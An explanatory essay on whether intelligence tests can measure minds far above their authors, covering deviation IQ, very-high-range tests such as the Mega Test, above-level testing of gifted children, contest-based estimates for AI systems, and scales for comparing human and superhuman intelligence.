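# Why IQ tests may fail to measure intelligence far above that of their authors

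## How an intelligence test produces a number, and the argument that it cannot reach far above its authors

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares how well a person does on a set of mental tasks with how well other people of about the same age do. Psychologists set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115 and about 2 percent score above 130. They use the tests mostly to diagnose learning disabilities and identify gifted children. It is much less clear whether such a test could rank minds far more able than the people who wrote it. These might be exceptional humans or a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. A common answer is that no such test could work, because its authors would have to ask questions they could not answer themselves.

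### From items to a score

A test consists of items, each of which is one question or task, such as a number series to continue, a word to define or a grid of figures with one missing. The authors write down the answer they will count as correct for each item, and these answers make up the answer key. Riot IQ, a test vendor, describes the usual next steps. The authors try a first pool of items on a varied group of people and use statistical analysis to find items that are too easy, too hard or biased against some group. They throw those out, assemble the final test from the rest and give it to a large representative sample, called the norm group.

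The norm group is what gives a raw score its meaning. Suppose a taker answers 44 items out of 60 correctly. The 44 means very little alone, since the authors could have turned it into a 30 or a 55 by choosing harder or easier items. A psychologist therefore looks up the share $p$ of the norm group that scored lower, and converts that share into a position on a bell curve:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

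Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the share of the norm group that scored lower into a number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below the average. If 84 percent scored lower, the function gives about 1 and the IQ is 115. If 97.7 percent did, it gives 2 and the IQ is 130. Psychologists call this a deviation IQ. Because it is a rank in a sample, the psychologist Grégoire, in *IQ*, calls IQ a relative measurement, not an objective one.

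The first tests worked differently. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, the philosopher Akbay traces their history from Alfred Binet, who built a scale with Théodore Simon in 1905 to find the Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. Binet and Simon sorted their items by age, so that an average child would reach the norm for their age, and checked the results against teachers' assessments. A child's mental age was the age whose typical performance the child matched. In the United States, Lewis Terman adapted the scale using statistics from 905 mostly white, middle-class Californian children. He divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old would get 125.

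The quotient had two faults. Its spread changed with age, so the same relative standing produced different numbers. A child two standard deviations below average scored 76 at six but 84 at fourteen. The quotient also made little sense for adults, because mental age levels off in the teens while actual age keeps rising, and different scales capped the age used in the calculation at different points between 14 and 18. David Wechsler abandoned mental age in his scale of 1939 and expressed raw scores in units of spread. He assigned 90 points to the performance one "probable error" (about 0.67 standard deviations) below the average of 100. This makes a full standard deviation about 14.8 points, close to the 15 used today.

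The bell curve also results partly from the test makers' choices. Terman got his nearly symmetrical distribution by selecting items, and the psychologist Quinn McNemar observed in 1942 that a different mix of item difficulties would have produced a different shape. Terman and his co-author Maud Merrill conceded in 1937 that they had to assume the normal curve in advance to get a scale with equal units.

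### Reliability, validity and the general factor

Such a score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives essentially the same result, whoever administers the test, and valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Measuring head circumference with a tape is very reliable but is not a valid test of intelligence. Test makers have confused the two. Akbay reports, for example, that Terman cited agreement between examiners as strong evidence that his scale was valid. Researchers can easily make the same mistake when they give human tests to machines. Standardised administration makes the procedure reproducible, but, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, it does not establish that the scores mean the same thing for an artificial system as for a person.

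Evidence that a test is valid has to come from outside the test, and for IQ tests it has come mainly from school grades, teachers' opinions and occupations. Akbay objects that these are not really independent, because exams resemble IQ tests and occupations depend on exams. The psychologist W. Joel Schneider is less concerned about this. In a 2014 Scientific American interview, *What Do IQ Tests Test?*, he said that IQ tests are valuable more for what they correlate with than for what they measure. Either way, this evidence covers only the abilities of people whose school and working lives someone has followed.

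People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called the general factor, or *g*, which they extract from the correlations between test scores. Whether *g* corresponds to a single power in the mind is disputed.

### The sceptical argument

The mathematician Khovanova (2012) argues in *Judging the Tail* that IQ tests are not fit to identify people near the top of the scale, because somebody has to write the tests and there is no reason to think that the writers are near the top themselves. She contrasts the tests with races, whose judges need only a stopwatch and a camera, and with the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. The medal committee needs mathematicians, but they do not have to be as talented as the winners, because understanding new mathematics is easier than creating it.

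She added an item that she had once got "wrong". It asked which of five shapes was least like the others. The keyed answer was the circle, since the other four were polygons. Khovanova had chosen the right triangle, the only shape without a symmetry. A reader of her blog replied that the circle also stands out by symmetry, because it has infinitely many. Even on this very easy item, the key depended on what the authors had thought of.

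Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A test ranks two takers only through items on which they perform differently.
2. Two minds far above the authors differ only on items that are very hard for humans.
3. An author can score an item only by knowing its correct answer.
4. An author knows only answers within human reach.

By this argument, the test cannot rank those two minds, because its authors cannot mark any item that could separate them.

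The first premise is close to a truism, but it concerns how takers perform, and two takers with identical scores can still go about the items differently. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to estimate the systems' ability when those scores no longer separate them. It uses their recorded working, with other systems of known ability for reference. If that succeeds, equal scores do not imply equal performance. This would not refute the premise, but a sceptic would have to show more than equal full marks.

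The third premise describes normal practice well. In exam-style benchmarks the test maker already knows the answers, as *UQ* (2025) notes. *UQ* instead uses questions that nobody has solved, so it has no answer key. Other AI models screen the answers and people check some of them, which makes the resulting pass rates indicative but not conclusive. *EigenBench* (2025) ranked 15 AI models on 448 graduate-level science questions using only the models' beliefs about one another's answers. The resulting order was 12 swaps of neighbours away from the true one, out of a possible 105, which is real evidence against the premise as worded. But the researchers could tell that the order was nearly right only because a human key existed, and agreement among takers is a poor guide to a taker far above the rest, because the others would reject its correct answers.

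Khovanova's comparison with a medal committee suggests a weaker point in the argument, which is premise 3. The committee judges work after seeing it, whereas someone writing a keyed test must settle the answers before anyone takes it. "Knowing the answer" could mean having found it or only being able to recognise it, and the argument works only if it means having found it.

AI researchers have made much the same argument. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people cannot do at least one of three things: reliably write questions at the frontier, verify a proposed reference answer, or evaluate a whole solution. They also raise a problem that the four premises leave out, which is that people may lose the ability to tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Failure by every test-taker would then no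 longer show that a question was hard. The abstract presents all this as a prospect if AI systems keep improving, while the introduction describes it as already happening.

### Authors have weeks and takers have minutes

As it stands, the argument has a gap. Premise 2 is about items that are very hard for humans and premise 4 is about answers outside human reach, but a very hard item can still be within reach. The usual reply to the sceptic relies on this difference. A taker has perhaps two minutes for an item and works alone from memory, while the author has weeks, reference books, and colleagues who try to find a second defensible answer. One 40-hour working week is 2,400 minutes, or 1,200 times what the taker gets. This is why people with an IQ of 120 can write items for people with an IQ of 140. The author may need an afternoon to be sure of an answer that the taker has to find in the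 time allowed.

Revision also helps. In the Scientific American interview, Schneider quotes Susan Sontag on her own writing: "what I write is smarter than I am. Because I can rewrite it." He describes test development similarly, as something like natural selection, in which good items survive from one edition to the next and bad ones drop out. After a century of this, a test can be better than anything one of its authors could have produced alone.

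So Khovanova's version of the argument is too hasty. Whether tests fail at the far end of the scale depends on how far the takers there are above the writers, so it isn't enough to show that the writers are not at that end themselves.

To rank two takers, the authors need at least one item that they can answer with all their time and help, and that only one of the takers solves under test conditions. Many such items exist when the takers are only slightly more able than the authors, because a small advantage in ability shows up largely as speed and fewer slips, and the authors can make up for both with extra time. Within the time limit, more able takers solve more of the items that the authors can answer. Once both takers solve all of these items, the test can't rank them, and giving the authors another month helps only if they find an item they can answer that one of the two would still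 miss.

The month may not be enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some other way. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. If the test's authors are to the test takers as the dog is to us, more time would not get them to the answers.

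The comparison with dogs may be unfair to people, because dogs do not write anything down, whereas humans with notation, libraries and many generations have solved problems that no individual could have solved from scratch. Perhaps a patient enough civilisation could eventually understand anything that a greater mind can. But the sceptic only needs to show that preparing the test would take too long, since a test that takes three centuries to prepare cannot rank anyone alive now.

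Even weak superhumanity reduces the authors' advantage. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can do about 33 hours of thinking within a two-minute limit, so the generous ratio of 1,200 to 1 shrinks to 1.2 to 1. The advantage was always one of working conditions. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a PhD with a good computer workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence.

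Mathematics benchmarks for AI went in about five years from grade-school arithmetic through competition problems to research-level questions that take experts days. Marro and colleagues observe that each generation of benchmarks took more specialised knowledge to write and more effort to verify, and stopped separating the best systems sooner. This is evidence that preparation time lets authors measure intelligence somewhat above their own, and that each further increase takes more work, but it does not show where the limit is.

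Field trials cannot replace the authors' knowledge at that point. They depend on people who pass some items and fail others, and test makers since Terman have discarded items that were too difficult. If everyone in the trial fails an item, it might be an excellent question for a more intelligent test-taker or its answer key might be wrong, and the trial data would look the same in both cases.

### Two doubts that are often mixed in

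Another doubt is that there are no people that far up the scale to form a norm group. This is a good objection to a particular number, such as an IQ of 300, because a deviation IQ is a rank among people and there are not enough people to define that rank. Including machines makes norming harder, since it is unclear which machines to average over, as *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) remarks. But two minds can be ranked without a norm group. If one solves a problem that the other cannot, and somebody can confirm the solution, then the first did better on that problem.

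The other doubt is that there may be no single ability by which to rank minds. Human tests rely on the assumption that the taker is more than a collection of specialised routines for answering common IQ questions. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that this is obviously true of a person but may be false of a computer, which could score respectably and be next to useless at anything else. If two minds each excel where the other is weak, test authors could know every correct answer and still have no single order to report. The four-premise argument rests on the opposite assumption, that one mind is more able than the other and the authors lack the means to find out which.

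## Rank in a population: why IQ runs out of people

A deviation IQ is a rank in a population. If $z$ is a person's distance from the average in standard deviations, the earlier formula shortens to

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

The bell curve gives a rarity for each value of $z$, meaning the share of people at or above it. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average, and about 1 person in 740 reaches it. The table below extends the calculation to higher IQs. Its last column shows how many people each rarity implies in a world population of about 8.3 billion.

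| IQ | Standard deviations above average | About 1 person in | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.00 | 44 | 190 million |
| 145 | 3.00 | 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4.00 | 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 21 million | 400 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 8 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 76 billion | 0.1 |

These figures follow from the definition, and nobody has checked the lower rows by counting. A test maker who reports an IQ of 180 is claiming that about 1 person in 21 million would score at least that high, whether or not anyone has tested that many people.

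Even if the norm group included everyone alive, the highest possible score would be about 195. Suppose two new minds join that group, one slightly smarter than the smartest human and the other vastly smarter. The vastly smarter one ranks first among 8.3 billion and scores about 195, while the other ranks second and scores about 193. The gap would be the same if the first were only slightly smarter than the second, because the score depends only on how many people rank higher or lower.

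Real norm groups run out of people at a much lower IQ. The top scorer in a sample of 2,000 is 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149. Psychologists also compare people with others of about the same age, so they divide the sample, and the top scorer among 200 people in one age band is at about 139. A test maker would need about sixteen samples of 2,000 to expect one person at 160 or above.

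### Where the higher numbers come from

Much higher scores still circulate. Many of them are childhood ratio IQs, an older measure calculated as mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old gets 200. Being five years ahead is remarkable, but it doesn't imply a rarity of 1 in 76 billion, as a deviation IQ of 200 would. The childhood score is therefore not comparable to other people's deviation IQs, even if an adult later quotes it alongside them.

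The choice of scale can also raise a person's IQ score without changing their rank. Some tests use a standard deviation of 16 points instead of 15, and the Cattell scale uses 24. A person who ranks one in a million scores 171 if the standard deviation is 15, 176 if it is 16 and 214 if it is 24.

Extended norms assign IQs to raw scores above the range for which the test maker has data. The test maker assumes that the relation between raw scores and IQ continues beyond that range. This is reasonable to try over a short distance, but the people who could show the assumption to be wrong are missing from the sample.

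### The Mega Test

Ronald Hoeflin published the Mega Test in the science magazine *Omni* in April 1985 and meant it to identify adults at the one-in-a-million level. It has 48 items: 24 verbal analogies, 12 spatial problems and 12 numerical ones. It had no time limit, although the instructions suggested spending no more than a month, and takers could use reference books and a pocket calculator. Takers therefore had much of the time and help that normally let an author write items above the author's own level.

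About 3,200 readers sent in their answers and got 15 right on average. To turn these raw scores into IQs, Hoeflin matched them with the scores readers reported from other tests they had taken earlier. A reviewer named Carlson objected that nobody supervised the takers or checked the earlier scores they reported, and that access to a good library would affect the result (Redvaldsen, 2020, *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?*).

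Mega Test scores also matched earlier test scores poorly. They correlated at 0.37 with scores on the Stanford–Binet, the American descendant of Binet's scale, and at only 0.14 with the adult Wechsler scale, though at about 0.56 with two other tests. This is partly because nearly all the takers were well above average, and a narrow range of ability weakens any correlation. But norms based on earlier tests are reliable only if scores on those tests correlate well with scores on the new one. The 38 people who reported a Stanford–Binet score averaged about 145, and many of them scored above the test's maximum for adults. Redvaldsen suspected that many of these scores dated from childhood and discarded them all.

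In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming* (1998), Hoeflin explains that he set his norms from 4 right (IQ 120) to 39 right (IQ 168) by comparing Mega Test scores with 222 college entrance scores that takers had reported. Above 39 he had no data and had to extrapolate, "and opinions vary on how that should be done". He was now inclined to continue in a straight line, which would move the one-in-a-million mark (IQ 176) from 43 right to 46. An earlier *Omni* column, reproduced on the website *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, had put that mark at 42 right. The Mega Society's *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics* describes its author's own rival norming from 1996, which used 98 pairs of scores and arrived at a ceiling of IQ 178.

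Redvaldsen's own renorming shows how little the test's content contributes to such numbers. He estimated from reported scores that the average taker, with 15 right, had an IQ of 137. He then ranked the 1,566 readers who got at least 15 right along the upper tail of the bell curve, which gave the best of them, with 45 right, an IQ of about 170. On the scale he used, about 1 person in 96 reaches 137, so the best of 1,566 such people is roughly 1 in 150,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. The top score would have been the same whatever the items were, even if the same readers had competed at crosswords.

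This method assumes that the readers who took part were a fair sample of everyone above 137. If the most able were especially keen to take part, the best taker is rarer than the method assumes and the top IQs are too low, but if they were less willing to spend a month on the test, the top IQs are too high. Redvaldsen concedes that his takers selected themselves, "possibly with excess time on their hands". He still thinks the test probably reaches the one-in-a-million level at 46, 47 or 48 right, scores that no *Omni* reader achieved. His table puts 42 right at an IQ of 163, or about 1 person in 24,000, whereas the *Omni* column had put it at one in a million.

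Hoeflin designed his later Titan Test to be harder, but its ceiling was lower when Redvaldsen normed it, at about 1 in 100,000. Only 391 readers took it, and they may have been a more select group. Harder items do not by themselves produce rarer scores, because a score's rarity depends on how many people reach it.

The Mega Test can still be useful for ranking people, even though the IQs assigned to their scores are largely guesswork. Someone with 45 right answers is probably better at such puzzles than someone with 30.

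### College entrance tests for twelve-year-olds

Psychologists have a sounder way to separate very able people, but only when they are children. They give a gifted child a test designed for older or more advanced pupils, which Warne (2012) calls above-level testing. The psychologist Julian Stanley used this method in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which he founded at Johns Hopkins University and which has followed such children for decades.

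*How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) traces the idea to 1968, when Stanley met a bored 12-year-old who was teaching programming to graduate students. Stanley gave him several tests, including the SAT, an American college entrance exam for 16- to 18-year-olds, and the boy scored well above the threshold for admission to Johns Hopkins. Stanley also had in mind Lewis Terman, who had selected children with high IQs for a study in the 1920s and turned away two future Nobel laureates in physics, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez. Stanley suspected that a test of quantitative reasoning would have identified them. In March 1972 he gave the mathematics part of the SAT to 450 bright children aged 12 to 14 from the Baltimore area, and many scored above the admissions cut-off of elite universities.

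In later searches, children who scored in about the top 3 percent on their ordinary school tests could then sit the SAT. Their SAT scores spread out much like those of final-year high school students, revealing differences that the school tests had hidden because the children's scores were bunched near the top. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that the researchers were by then following more than 5,000 people in five cohorts.

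Differences in scores on the harder test correspond to differences later in life. One study followed 320 people who, before turning 13, scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or at least 630 in the verbal part. Only about 1 child in 10,000 scores that high in either subject. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports that 44 percent of them earned doctorates, counting medical and law degrees, compared with 2 percent of the general population and about 23 percent of people in the top 1 percent. In a replication with 259 students from a separate talent search at Duke University, 37 percent earned doctorates (Medical Xpress, *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments*, 2016).

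Ability still made a difference within the top 1 percent. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,975 participants for 20 years. The top quarter earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science and more tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter. They were also significantly more likely to hold patents, at 13.2 percent compared with 4.8 percent. An ordinary school test could hardly have distinguished these two groups.

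It is harder to say how much of the later success the scores explain. The writer Erik Hoel, in a passage that a reader quotes under Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, objects that the researchers did more than observe. Some 95 percent of the 1-in-10,000 cohort skipped grades, took college courses early or otherwise sped up their schooling. Clynes reports that grade-skippers in the study were 60 percent more likely to earn doctorates or patents than similarly able children who stayed with their age group, so the objection has some force. A high score at 12 led to opportunities as well as measuring something. Still, it would be odd if those opportunities explained the whole difference, since the children had answered questions that their classmates could not.

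The 1-in-10,000 cohort also shows how extended norms can inflate scores. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) gave these 320 children an average "estimated IQ" of 186. It assumed that a combined SAT score of 800 marked the top 1 percent of the population, and added 16 IQ points, a full standard deviation, for every 141 SAT points above that. But 141 points was the standard deviation among children in the talent search, who already came from the top 3 percent or so and therefore differed less than people in general do. If the screening had selected exactly the ability in question, one standard deviation inside the group would equal only about 0.35 of one in the whole population, or under 6 IQ points. The screening was imperfect, so 141 SAT points should have added somewhere between 6 and 16 IQ points.

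The estimated average IQ of 186 cannot be a rank in the population, because the population was too small. On a scale with a standard deviation of 16, about 1 person in 26 million scores 186 or above. Roughly 14 million American children reached the qualifying age between 1980 and 1983, when the cohort qualified, so the expected number at that level is about 0.5. An average of 186 implies about 160 such children in this cohort alone. The researchers had established a rarity of 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 160.

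The SAT scores are more relevant than the estimate to whether people can test minds greater than their own. They show that people who are indistinguishable at the top of one test can differ a great deal on a harder one, and that the difference has consequences. They do not show that anyone can write a test for minds above their own. The adults who wrote the SAT knew the answers to its algebra questions, and a 12-year-old who scores 700 is doing what a strong 17-year-old does. The method relies on giving children a test made for an older age group, and adults have no older group whose test they could take. Even the SAT had little room left to measure the best of the children. Kell and colleagues note that the 21 who later took degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics at about 13.

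### Turning contest results into IQ

Mathematics contests seem to offer a way to estimate IQs above the range of IQ tests. Their problems are much harder than IQ items, and the organisers publish how many people reach each level. One can count the people who do as well as a given taker, divide the population by that number to find how rare that performance is, and convert the rarity to an IQ using the bell curve. One can also apply the method to an AI system, because it depends only on how rare an equally good human would be.

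The calculation gives the following figures for the United States, which has about 4.1 million people in each year of birth. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a selective later round of the national school contest. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading world contest for school students, with six problems worth 42 points in all.

| Level | Americans per year | Rarity | "Mathematical IQ" | AI system at about this level |
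|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies for the AIME | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Wins a place on the IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof, one point short of gold (2024) |
| Wins an IMO gold medal | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think, 35 points (2025) |
| Gets a perfect IMO score | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note 3.0, 42 points (2026) |

On this estimate, the best AI systems had a mathematical IQ of at least 177 by July 2026, and only about 40 Americans of any age were at that level.

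The last row still needs independent confirmation that contest officials graded Celia and dots-note 3.0 in the same way as the human contestants. Press reports of the two systems' perfect scores in 2026 rely on accounts from their companies, Huawei for Celia and Xiaohongshu for dots-note 3.0. In 2025, by contrast, the contest's own coordinators graded the solutions from Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think.

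Even if the scores are right, and although small errors in rarity matter little because doubling it at this level adds only about two IQ points, the conversion to IQ assumes that everyone took part. Only a minority of teenagers ever enter a mathematics contest, and fewer still train for one over several years. Nobody knows what fraction of those who could have made the American team with the same training ever tried. If it was only 1 in 20, there would be 120 such people in each year of birth instead of 6. The rarity would fall to 1 in 34,000 and the IQ from 170 to 160.

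A team place is also a poor unit, because a country may send at most six students, however many strong ones it has. In a country the size of Iceland, with about 4,500 births a year, six places work out to 1 in 750. The formula then gives an Icelandic team member an IQ of 145 and an American one 170, even if they have the same score. Perfect scores avoid this problem, but only one American gets one every two years, so there are very few to count.

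A further step is to treat rank in contest mathematics as rank in intelligence. The two are imperfectly correlated, so someone who is extreme in one is usually less extreme in the other. If contest skill and IQ correlated at 0.6, to pick a figure for illustration, a perfect scorer who is 5.2 standard deviations above average in contest skill would have an expected IQ of about 146. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 162. The precocious children show the same pattern. Of the 320, 185 were much stronger in mathematics than in verbal reasoning. They averaged 3.5 standard deviations above other talent-search participants in mathematics but only 1.4 above them in the verbal part. Because Lubinski and colleagues grouped these children by that imbalance, the averages exaggerate it, but the group made up more than half of the cohort.

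Finally, a score of 42 out of 42 gives only a lower bound on ability. A system that barely solved all six problems and one that found them trivial would both get an IQ of 177. The calculation can support the modest claim that few people would have done as well on those six problems. Calling the result an IQ suggests that the system would also match a person with that IQ on other tasks, and the contest provides no evidence about that.

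### An IQ of 6,455

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the general problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). Even if we knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have no idea what it could do.

As a rank, the number is absurd. It lies 423.7 standard deviations above average, and the bell curve makes it about 1 person in

$$3 \times 10^{38{,}979}$$

The number of atoms in the observable universe is usually estimated at around $10^{80}$. If each atom were a planet with eight billion people, the highest IQ in a norm group of all those people would be about 400. An IQ of 6,455 therefore can't represent a rank in any possible population, so whoever assigned it must have obtained it another way, for instance by extending a formula far beyond the data.

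Even a correct number would not help much. An IQ of 130 is informative only because psychologists have seen how people with similar scores do at school and at work. Such correlations do not extend indefinitely. Doctorates are held by 2 percent of the general population, 23 percent of the top 1 in 100, and 44 percent of the top 1 in 10,000. If each further hundredfold increase in rarity added another 21 percentage points, everyone with an IQ above about 192 would hold a doctorate, so a higher score could not predict a greater chance of having one.

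A more basic difficulty, Bostrom pointed out, is that we would not even know whether the AI with an IQ of 6,455 had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, since it might only have special routines for solving typical test questions. Before using the score to predict what such a system could do, someone would have to test it on other tasks to find out whether its abilities correlate as human abilities do.

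## The line from village idiot to Einstein and beyond

Describing an AI as having an IQ of 6,455 places it on the same line as people, only much further along. The best-known picture of that line is in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because people only deal socially with other people. He drew a longer line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and it extends right towards minds such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet.

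If the drawing is right, everyone who has ever written a test is in one short stretch near the left of the line, while test takers could be anywhere along the rest. So it matters what distances on the line represent.

Yudkowsky put the village idiot next to Einstein because he considered their brains similar in design. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he likened any genetic differences between them to "engine tweaks". He argued that a chimp's brain differs from either man's far more than the two men's brains differ from each other. He had no comparable evidence for the part of the line beyond Einstein, where his examples came from science fiction. He admitted that arguing from fiction is a fallacy, but he thought that reading it helps people imagine minds unlike their own.

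The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless and attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He also credited the researcher Carl Shulman with noticing that some academics who discuss enhanced humans seem to have in mind an evenly spaced scale of mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" and Einstein. Even an enhanced human falls short of Einstein on that scale.

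Readers who commented on the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias found weaknesses in its anatomical argument. One remarked that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, which would make the distance from mouse to Einstein tiny as well. A list of shared brain structures therefore can't show that Einstein is nearer to the idiot than to the mouse. Another reader accepted the order of the points but asked, "what is the scale?"

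### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place could be a minute or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences in the quantity measured. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Every 10 decibels, for example, means ten times the power, so a sound of 60 decibels has a thousand times the power of one of 30.

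Suppose someone assigns five minds the invented values in the table and marks them on a line one metre long. Only the order of the values matters for now.

| Mind | Value | Position on a linear line | Position on a logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 0.001 mm | 0 cm |
| Chimp | 10 | 0.01 mm | 17 cm |
| Village idiot | 100 | 0.1 mm | 33 cm |
| Einstein | 1,000 | 1 mm | 50 cm |
| Superintelligence | 1,000,000 | 100 cm | 100 cm |

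On the linear scale, Einstein is 0.1 percent of the way along, and one pencil mark would cover him, the idiot, the chimp and the mouse. On the logarithmic scale, he is halfway along. Someone who knew only the order could just as well have chosen the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which give the even spacing that Shulman noticed. All three spacings fit the order, so the spacing in Yudkowsky's drawing has no meaning without a unit.

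The linear scale in the table looks like his drawing but contradicts his claim that the idiot is much closer to Einstein than to the chimp. It puts the idiot 900 units from Einstein and only 90 from the chimp. On the logarithmic scale, the two gaps are equal.

Other values fit that claim better, such as 1,000 for the idiot and 2,000 for Einstein, with the rest unchanged. On the logarithmic line, the idiot is then 5 cm from Einstein and 33 cm from the chimp, as Yudkowsky would want, but Einstein is at 55 cm, past the middle. On the linear line, both men are again within the first two millimetres, but the gap between them (1,000) is slightly larger than the gap between the idiot and the chimp (990).

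The whole drawing can still be right, but only if we accept what its scale implies. If the axis is linear and the chimp's value is negligible, Einstein must be less than twice as intelligent as the village idiot. If the axis is logarithmic and Einstein, with a value of 2,000, is a twentieth of the way along it, the mind at the right-hand end must have a value of about $10^{66}$. Yudkowsky did not commit himself to either.

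### Where the logarithmic reading comes from

The essay doesn't mention logarithms, though people sometimes describe its drawing as logarithmic. The idea already appeared in the comments on Overcoming Bias, where one reader called Yudkowsky's scale "more logarithmic" and the academics' scale "more linear", and complained that neither was consistently one or the other. A logarithmic axis fits the human part of the drawing, because it squeezes together large values that differ by a small factor. But it would also shorten the long empty stretch on the right, so it fits that part badly.

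Another reader recommended the Sentience Quotient, a logarithmic scale on which all humans are at about +13 and a superintelligence could reach 50. This scale at least has a unit, but as another commenter pointed out, it measures how efficiently something processes information. A Josephson junction, a superconducting switch, would score around 23 without being smart.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, according to Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Bostrom also writes, in a sentence quoted on the site organism.earth, that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" in a less parochial view. This is again a claim about resemblance, and it includes no unit or logarithm.

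*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, compares measuring gaps by differences with measuring them by ratios. Alexander tried the encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander said he didn't know which way to think about it. A commenter suggested logarithms, and another replied that subtracting logarithms is the same as comparing ratios.

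More recent writers on AI often start from computing power, where growth is normally counted in factors of ten. The title of a post by tickybob (2025), *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, uses this logarithmic scale, since an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The first reply objected that computing power does not tell us much about intelligence.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers two ways to measure how much ability extra computing power adds. One is rank among the people in a profession, where each step up makes the worker ten times rarer. The other, which its author prefers, counts standard deviations within the profession, because rank seems to understate the gains near and beyond the top of the human range. On a bell curve, each further step in rank takes fewer standard deviations. Going from 1 in a thousand to 1 in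 a million adds 1.7, and going on to 1 in a billion adds only 1.2. A system that gains the same number of standard deviations each year therefore rises in rank faster and faster, and soon there are no people left to compare it with.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky did propose a unit of his own, though he did not put it on the drawing. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he measured a mind by how small a target it hits. List all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by how much the mind prefers them. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power is

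$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a mind that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the mind scores 2 bits. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match or beat scores 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves that chance, so 40 bits corresponds to about one in a trillion.

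Measuring in bits also suggests why the human range looks so wide to humans. Yudkowsky observed that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, although a chimp or a snail might never reach them. Suppose Einstein's solution to some problem is worth 1,000 bits and the village idiot's is worth 980. People who take the idiot's solution for granted credit Einstein with 20 bits and the idiot with none, but the two solutions differ by only 2 percent when counted from random noise.

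But a difference of 20 bits also means that Einstein's target is a million times smaller than the idiot's. The two men are very close together on a line marked in bits, but if the line shows the reciprocal of target size, Einstein is a million times further out than the idiot. So even after choosing the outcome, the preferences and the method of counting, we still have to choose between a linear and a logarithmic axis.

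The number of bits also depends on what "random" means, a concern that *How to measure optimisation power* raised in 2012. For example, producing a particular four-word phrase of 23 characters, including spaces, is worth 109 bits if the alternative is typing letters and spaces at random, but only 44 bits if the alternative is drawing four words at random from a list of 2,000.

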